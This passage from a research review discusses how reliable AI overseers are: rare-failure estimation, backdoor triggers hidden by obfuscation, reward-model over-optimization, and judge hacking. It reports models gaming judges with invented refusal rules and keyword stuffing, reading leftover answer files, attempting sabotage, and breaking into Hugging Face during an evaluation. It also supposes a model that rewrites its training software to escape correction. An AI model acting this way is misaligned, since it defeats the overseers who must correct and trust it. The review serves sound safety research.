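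No method can be accurate for every model, because computing such probabilities exactly is at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. ARC considers a model that misbehaves when its input solves a logic puzzle. If the puzzle has 200 clauses and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². This estimate equals the average over randomly chosen puzzles, but it could be far too low for a puzzle that training has selected because it has many solutions. ARC hopes to correct the estimate using information about how training chose the puzzle.

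### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this kind of estimate on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish, and estimated how often a model would output a particular token next. The target tokens had true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then limited each estimation method to the compute needed for 65,536 runs.

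One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution and t is the target token, the estimate is the average over samples from q of

(p(x) / q(x)) · [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0]

An input that is 10,000 times as likely under q therefore counts for one ten-thousandth as much. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, with a technique adapted from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

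The other family, activation extrapolation, can be used without finding an input that produces the token. Its main method splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from each of the others. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method generalizes the two-signal calculation and likewise assumes that the two parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

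Both versions of importance sampling beat the main extrapolation method. Of the two, adjusting tokens separately worked better on smaller models, and the random walk worked better on larger ones. The bell-curve method did barely better than always giving the best constant estimate.

This was a setback for ARC's original hope, because importance sampling works by finding failing inputs. Training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training, which does not help with the RSA-2048 rule. Wu and Hilton point out that extrapolation should do better in some cases. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash.

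The experiment couldn't include a case like this. To know the true rates, the researchers had to choose targets that brute-force sampling could find, and even the rarest appeared about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The results are good evidence that search beats current extrapolation methods when search is possible, but much weaker evidence about failures that no search can find, which were the reason for the project. The targets were also single tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas the failures that worry ARC involve long sequences of actions.

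Hilton (2025) still argued in *Low probability estimation* that methods that look inside the model are more promising than methods that only observe its behaviour. His example was a model that waits for a future year.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that the ranking of methods depends partly on how they are scored. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Wu and Hilton made this adjustment partly because the methods often returned zero, for which the original score is undefined. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that can handle zeros. They report that importance sampling often finds nothing for the rarest tokens, while the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate because it treats dependent parts as independent.

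Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token and generates similar states from them. If each stage keeps half the states, 30 stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. When the score penalised high and low estimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high.

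Overestimates are safer than underestimates in an audit for catastrophic risk, but they make it harder to clear a good model. The new method has its own source of error, because it generates states from a simplified distribution fitted to the model's activations. If real activations have unusual structure that the fit misses, the estimate will be wrong.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

Another approach works on much larger models but uses only their output probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query that produced a harmless answer might still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measure this chance for each query in a small test, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate to a larger number of queries.

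They found that if p is the highest chance of a harmful answer among n queries, −log p tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and a further third gives about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer could therefore expect harmful answers without having seen one.

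The team tested this on several Claude models, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the ten with the highest risk.

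Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, such as a statement about how to make chlorine gas. In a smaller trial, the team sampled whole answers and counted any that contained the key information. The forecasts there were right in 75% of cases about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest chance were off by about 5 percentage points on average, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does when it can act.

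Angell, Singhal and colleagues also consider the randomness in a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Safety tests mostly look for dangerous inputs, but a model that receives billions of queries a day will sometimes give a harmful answer to a query it usually handles well.

A factor of ten is good accuracy for planning a product launch. But Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, and they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase. Their attackers also don't adapt to the model's answers. A hidden trigger would be even harder to forecast. The RSA-2048 model has practically no chance of misbehaving on any query without the factors, so even its ten riskiest test queries would give no sign of the rule. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but this model's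 chance of failure jumps when a query contains the factors.

### The trigger-detection game

ARC also studied whether a defender could recognise a trigger when it arrives. Because an attacker who can choose any trigger will generally win, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which chance picks the trigger:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1 for each input. The function must belong to an agreed class.
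2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the complete function and knows the attacker's limit ε. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it appears, whereas an adversary in training would have to find it. Earlier work had shown that it can be infeasible to tell whether a function contains a trigger without seeing the trigger.

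Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can win depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can give every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, so rarer triggers are easier to detect.

Suppose the defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, few enough that they probably include none the attacker changed. The defender learns a new function from these answers and checks whether it agrees with the original on the suspicious input. The new function is unlikely to reproduce a very narrow exception, so disagreement suggests that the input is a trigger. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote makes the check more reliable.

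Relearning may take far too long in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that any class that can be learned efficiently, in a standard sense, can also be defended efficiently. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, probably including decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks receives one input in 2ᵏ.

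Suppose the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. Any input that reaches both the trigger's leaf in the old tree and its leaf in the new tree gets a changed answer. The depths of these two leaves must therefore add up to at least 60, so at least one leaf is 30 or more questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than one time in a million. The trigger was picked at random, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the new tree. The defender only has to run the input through the tree once and flag it if it reaches a very deep leaf.

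No efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour.

The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker makes a version with an altered key that works on every input except the trigger, writes in the wrong answer for the trigger, and scrambles the resulting code. To a defender without the original key, the right and wrong answers both look like coin flips, so the defender can do hardly any better than guess whether the answer for the trigger is right.

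### What the game implies for trained networks

The theorem rules out a general method for detecting deception that works on every possible circuit, but leaves open whether one could work on the circuits that gradient descent finds. The proof needs an attacker who deliberately scrambles a circuit, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in the looser sense that its weights are hard to interpret.

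The positive results don't directly apply to deceptive models either. In the game, the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its training and could depend on information it has learned about its developers. Relearning may also fail to protect against deception, because if one training run produced a deceptive model, a similar run might produce another.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how the function computes its answer. If a monitor could identify the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is no longer in training, it wouldn't matter how the trigger arose. But they know of few such defences, and a simple version can fail. They describe a logical formula that gives a wrong answer on exactly one input. On ordinary inputs, every small part of the formula regularly receives every possible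 combination of signals, so a monitor that checked one part at a time for unusual activity would miss the error.

Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can watch the whole training process. In the proof, a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. A record of training might similarly let developers detect problems that are hidden in the finished weights.

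### ARC's progress since 2025

In 2025, ARC narrowed its aim to outperforming random sampling at predicting what neural networks will do. Eric (2025) says in *ARC progress update* that ARC made conceptual and theoretical progress faster that year than at any time since he first interned there in 2022.

The work centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that, for any network architecture, some method can estimate the average behaviour of randomly chosen networks at least as well as sampling does, without assuming that a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone wants to know how many of the numbers up to a billion have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. A method of the kind ARC wants would start from an estimate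 of 50% and keep it for the unchecked numbers unless it found a structural reason to change it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one of the main successes, an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The algorithm uses a network's weights to track how the statistics of the input change from layer to layer. For networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, it estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling, on average over such networks. This is real progress on the mathematical problem, but a random network hasn't been trained, so it has no learned trigger to find. Even a quite accurate estimate of the average output can also miss a one-in-a-billion failure.

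To deal with trained networks, ARC plans to watch training, record each new piece of structure as the network learns it, and give it to the estimator. If a model learned a fact it could use in a harmful plan, the estimator would receive that fact too. The researcher describing this plan thinks it is necessary to get around the kind of scrambling used in the circuit theorem. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on defining which behaviour the estimator should count as good or bad.

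Christiano, who left ARC in 2024, returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its work as a backup in case existing alignment methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. He is fairly confident that the behaviour of neural networks has explanations of the kind mathematicians and physicists find elsewhere. ARC is also betting that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the networks, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

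He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

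## Do learned evaluators hold up when models are trained against them?

Training a model to lower ARC's risk estimates, or those of Hubinger's judge, would optimize the model against those estimates. The original argument for an overseer that never fails assumed that training would find any mistake the overseer makes. Researchers have since tested this assumption on learned evaluators, which are models trained to score or judge other models' answers.

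### Rising scores and falling quality

The typical result is over-optimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. Measuring true quality would normally take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against one of these.

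They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

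Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much of the optimization goes into real improvement, and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's errors outweigh that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. Under best-of-n, quality peaks with a gain of 0.6 at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives a higher evaluator score but a true gain of only 0.45.

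Larger evaluators had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise any more than one with 1.2 billion, though the team tried only those two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Simple random noise in the evaluator can't explain the fall. If half of the variation in scores were noise of this kind, half of each increase in score would still be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never drop.

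The problem remains when there is no separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

### How much pressure can an evaluator take?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then after M comparisons the average gain can be at most

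σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and even if someone always picked the best relevant one, their gain would grow only slowly with the number of answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did grow roughly as the square root of log M.

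This growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify choosing among at most about ten times as many answers. The bound limits the gain but doesn't imply that quality must fall. In the mathematical model, an ideal evaluator gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so optimizing too hard against it wastes effort without making the answers worse. Quality falls with real evaluators because they overrate some unfamiliar answers.

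### Judges that reason

An evaluator that reasons before giving a score might make fewer such mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with and without this reasoning step to agree with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds did almost equally well.

When models were trained against judges that scored answers without reasoning first, the familiar over-optimization appeared. Models trained against judges that reasoned first earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but their answers showed that one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model, had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule that supposedly prohibited them, and declare its own refusal appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0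 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

The team had already added a rule against such tricks to the judges' instructions, because models in early trials had tried to game the scores. The result also shows a weakness in the method Gao and colleagues introduced. If the model used as ground truth misses the same flaws as the evaluator, measured quality can keep rising while the answers become useless.

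Mathematics provides a more reliable check because researchers can compare each answer with the correct one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a judge considered correct. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer. These are the results for the smaller model with three of the judges:

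| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge in the table was larger than the model it judged, so a more capable overseer isn't automatically safe. But more accurate judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers. By late in training, the 7-billion-parameter judge in the table accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges in the study accepted between 76% and 99%. Judges of similar size from different developers also differed a lot.

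Wang checked whether the training itself was at fault by rewarding correct answers instead. This raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points but did not detectably improve the smaller model's. The judges therefore didn't cause the smaller model's failure to improve, though the weaker judges probably caused its decline.

These results bear on Christiano's hope that an overseer smarter than the model could make worst-case reliability achievable. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger capability advantage over the model was fooled sooner, even though some researchers expect exploitation to depend on that gap. At least in these small models, the judge's own accuracy seems to matter more than the gap, but with only 12 pairings of judge and model, Wang couldn't formally separate the two effects.

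### A superhuman player with a beginner's weakness

Go is a test case for whether exceptionally strong programs are also reliable. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned through a loop that resembles iterated amplification without a human. Its neural network plays better when it can search ahead through moves, and it is trained to imitate the results of that search. The improved network then searches again.

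Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by letting it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, it learned to win more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. The adversary lost to amateurs, but it had learned to lead KataGo into a type of blunder that people easily avoid. Human experts could copy the strategy, and it also worked against other strong programs.

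The adversary had first found a different, much simpler trick, which worked when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers blocked it with a fixed rule and repeated the training, and the adversary then found the more serious weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from known attacks to its training games. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. Finally, they built a program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

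| Program | Search steps per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, late 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. But another adversary still won 42% against far more search, using about a quarter of the compute spent on the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. A person who understood the original could easily have defended against the others, but the programs had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

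Each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training as possible ways to find more attacks with the same compute.

A Go program chooses moves rather than grading work, so the results don't directly measure how an overseer would do. But reinforcement learning against a fixed evaluator gives a model much the same opportunity the adversaries had, because it can try repeatedly and keep whatever works. Go should also favour the defender, since the program only needs to win a game with clear rules and already plays far better than any human. These are strong reasons to doubt that running an amplification loop for longer would be enough to make its overseer reliable.

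### Can developers harden a judge?

Help with finding mistakes can strengthen a language judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini model against a weaker, fixed judge. When the judge worked alone, the model soon learned to exploit it and got worse at the task. When a critic argued against each answer before the judge decided, the judge's performance held up throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. The study reports that this recovered 45% of the performance gap.

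Models exploited weaker judges faster, but an extra round of debate could compensate. This is encouraging for amplification, which also tries to improve an overseer's judgments by giving it help. The result doesn't settle the disagreement about the capability gap, because a weaker judge is both further behind the model and worse at judging.

A judge tuned to agree with people may not agree with them beyond the examples used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. The judge had in effect been over-optimized for the tuning examples before anyone used it to improve another system.

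Better reward design can also reduce exploitation without ending it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that work with more than text, reports that the lowest rate of reward hacking was 11.9%, reached by the largest model (32 billion parameters) with an improved reward. When the reward was poor, scaling up still left the model learning from a signal that on average pointed the wrong way.

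These studies changed the judge's instructions, its helpers or the reward it gave. None of them hardened a judge over many rounds and then trained a fresh adversary against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. A judge that resists one training run may therefore still be easy to fool in the next.

Developers can also replace the evaluator regularly, so that a model never trains for long against the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If k evaluators each cover an equal part of the total distance d, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

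R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs are k times as large. The formula assumes that each new evaluator starts afresh with the same α and β. Gao and colleagues hadn't tested this assumption and expected it to fail when k was large. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that retraining the evaluator with new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each repetition helps less. Amplification also replaces its overseer every round, but some old mistakes are likely to carry over.

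### Does the model aim at the score?

A model can learn to fool its judge without trying to. In one answer from Wang's experiment, every step was right except the final sum, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted the answer, and nothing in it suggests that the model was reasoning about the judge.

Other cases look more deliberate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the invented rules came with a statement that the refusal was appropriate, which only makes sense if it was written for a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automated system that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its scores. After finding that the judge favoured certain keywords, the system made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. In early tests without adequate restrictions, agents also opened files left over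 from previous evaluations and used them as an answer key. No model was trained in these tests, so they show only that an automated loop for improving a score can encourage such behaviour.

In a training experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, learning to cheat on programming tasks led a model to attempt sabotage, which is stronger evidence that exploiting a scorer can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The incident doesn't establish what training had taught the agents, but it shows that interest in a scorer can lead to serious harm outside the test.

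Gao and colleagues warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator on purpose, and that their curves might not hold for models that were. A model that looks for weaknesses in its evaluator could find one long before the curves predict a fall in quality.

### Pressure under different training schemes

How much an evaluator's weaknesses matter depends on how it is used. The research institute FAR.AI, whose researchers also led the Go studies, compared training schemes in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*. For each scheme, it estimated how able the main system would be to exploit the model that helps train or check it, and how much incentive it would have to do so. The ratings are subjective:

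| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

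Imitative amplification gets a low rating for incentive partly because an imitator is not trained to raise a score. During amplification, it also has good reason to avoid sending its copies questions that would make them fail. The ability rating is high because a model that consults copies of itself may be able to identify exactly those questions. If one copy does receive such a question, its error can spread.

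This argument is plausible, but it depends on the overseer searching very little. Suppose that in each round H asks for ten answers and keeps the one the evaluator rates highest, and the next model learns to reproduce that choice exactly. If the evaluator stays the same, two rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 100 answers, and four rounds to choosing the best of 10,000. With the α and β from the earlier example, the true gain would be about 0.50 after the first round, then 0.60, 0.57 and 0.49. Mild selection in each round can therefore add up to strong optimization, unless the overseer's blind spots change between rounds.

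The experiments support the claim that learned evaluators fail when models are trained against them hard enough, but not the stronger claim that an evaluator must be perfect before developers train against it at all. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing against imperfect evaluators improved the answers at first, and better evaluators held up under more optimization. Developers could therefore get useful work from a flawed overseer by limiting how hard they train against it.

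To find that limit, however, they need an independent measure of quality. The researchers had a larger model or an answer key, but amplification is meant for tasks where no one has either. The curves also show only average quality, so an answer that does irreversible damage could appear well before the peak. FAR.AI's definition of success allows an attacker to permanently trick AI systems into giving up 10% more in a trade, but rules out exploits that lead to catastrophe. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of reaching even that standard before AI transforms society.

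## Is worst-case reliability needed at all?

Good average behaviour may be enough for many uses of AI, as long as people can notice and correct the exceptions. Much of the argument for this weaker requirement comes from Christiano himself.

### How much error can a reward absorb?

When Christiano proposed voting among copies in 2016, he noted that reinforcement learning already tolerates some unreliability in the overseer. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, its failures change the expected reward for any action by at most 0.01. A model trained on that reward should still avoid highly undesirable actions.

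Suppose an overseer fails 1% of the time. It normally scores an honest cost estimate 0.8 and a faked one 0, but when it fails it might give either one any score from 0 to 1. The honest estimate then earns at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 on average and the faked one at most 0.01, so the honest estimate still scores at least 0.782 higher. A model trained to imitate the overseer has no such protection, because if 1% of the overseer's answers are malign, the model learns to give malign answers 1% of the time.

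Christiano acknowledged that some risk would remain because training doesn't find the best policy exactly. If the model's average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible, it could still fake about one estimate in 780 (0.001 divided by 0.782). A system that combined many such estimates would fail more often.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer fails at random. Reinforcement learning protects well against random failures but poorly against consistent ones. If the overseer approves the same 1% of fakes every time, training may well find them, as it found the learned judges' consistent weaknesses.

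### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Retraining can remove some consistent weaknesses if somebody notices them. Christiano told Dai that a model may do worse when its inputs change, but that the total loss over time is basically bounded if developers keep training it on the new inputs. Competing developers would generally face the same problem.

Christiano developed this idea in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the model's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

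To make this precise, let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and then acts as an aligned system would at every later step. Let ρ be a limit on how much Uₜ can differ between two outputs. Let k be the delay in retraining, so that data from step t can influence decisions from step t + k onwards. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than some constant multiple of

ρk√T

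compared with an aligned model. Christiano's argument starts from the fact that the losses add up. If y*ₜ is what the aligned model would output at step t, the total loss is

Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Each term is the harm from one decision, assuming everything afterwards goes well. Training that keeps the average term small therefore keeps the total small. The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while they make decisions.

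For example, suppose a model decides how long each bus should wait for late passengers. A bad decision wastes at most $20 of people's time, and developers retrain the model after every ten decisions. Leaving out the constant, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 20 × 10 × 100 = $20,000, or $2 per decision. After a million decisions it is $200,000, or 20 cents per decision. The model may do badly when a new route opens, but passengers will then complain and developers will retrain it. The developers don't have to foresee the new route or search for inputs that would make the model fail.

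The theory proves such bounds only for a simple class of training problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano thought it was still reasonable to expect a similar bound, partly because any difficulty in finding the best model would also hold back unaligned competitors. He also assumed a good objective. Nobody can calculate the true utilities, since it may take years to learn which of two decisions was better.

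Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people didn't understand the steps. It seems premature to conclude, as a later commenter on his essay did, that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. In the experiments on learned judges, models came to win approval for worse answers without any sudden catastrophe. Retraining won't correct this if the people who label the new data miss the same flaws.

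### When one decision ends the corrections

Now suppose the transit agency asks a model to run its computer systems, including the servers developers use to retrain the model. The model makes 999,999 good decisions out of a million. In the other one, it changes the training software so that later corrections no longer affect it.

The model's average behaviour is excellent, but the bound gives no protection, because the cost of that one decision includes everything the model can do once nobody can correct it. If ρ is $10 billion and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is $100 trillion. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because the argument relies on retraining, and retraining no longer works.

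Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes such cases, because it requires that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. He divided alignment roughly into low-stakes problems and "handling catastrophes". He chose to start with low stakes partly because he could define that problem precisely and didn't yet know how to formulate the other one. He also expected a good objective to resemble the specification that adversarial training needs. Starting with low stakes therefore postpones the need for worst-case reliability but doesn't remove it.

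Many real settings lie between these two examples. In the testing arithmetic, the risk falls sharply if people can survive the first failure and respond to it. Developers can make a setting safer by giving the model fewer permissions, which reduces ρ, or by monitoring and retraining it faster, which reduces k.

This approach still needs a worst-case guarantee about the model's surroundings, because a limit on the damage from one decision must hold whatever the model tries. That may be easier than guaranteeing the model's behaviour, since an engineer can specify exactly what it means for a computer to have no internet connection, but nobody can define deception that precisely. However, a sufficiently capable model may find a gap the engineer overlooked.

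### Would imitation be safe enough?

Developers might need less protection if they avoided reinforcement learning. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and concludes that all six are flawed. They include a 2019 argument about deceptive models by Hubinger and colleagues, a 2016 argument by Christiano, and two arguments by Yudkowsky.

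There is a simple mathematical reason to find their conclusion plausible. Suppose that, over a whole task, an imitator's probability of doing any set of things differs from the person's by at most δ. Then

P(imitator causes a catastrophe) ≤ P(person causes a catastrophe) + δ

If a careful person would cause a catastrophe once in a billion tasks and δ is one in a million, the imitator's risk is at most about one in a million. The imitator's training doesn't reward it for finding an action the person would never have considered.

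The difficulty lies in showing that δ is small enough. Suppose the imitator gives probability ε to a catastrophic action that the person would never take, and otherwise copies the person perfectly. This increases its usual training loss by only

−log(1 − ε) ≈ ε

When ε is one in a million, developers would be very unlikely to notice the difference. A hidden trigger that never appears in training wouldn't change the loss at all. To trust the imitator, developers also need a reason to believe that imitation learning wouldn't produce such a trigger, so it matters whether the argument about deceptive models is sound.

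If Cohen and Hutter are right, the case for adding relaxed adversarial training to imitative amplification is weaker. The overseer would still have to give acceptable answers, but it would have less reason to search each new model for a hidden objective, because distillation would rarely create one.

Their conclusion is about imitating humans, though. In the first round of amplification, the model imitates a person who consults a weak model, which is fairly close to imitating a human. After many rounds, it imitates a large group of model copies, and no human has behaved like that group. The inequality still applies, but with the group's risk in place of the person's, so the model inherits whatever risk the group already has, plus δ for each round.

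The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use a great deal to train frontier models in 2026.

### A safety case that tolerates errors

Safety-critical industries write safety cases, and don't usually try to prove that nothing can go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition allows some risk, and lets the argument depend on where and how people will use the system.

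In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main worry is sabotage, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, so that one system can point out flaws in another's work. The safety case has to establish four things:

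1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
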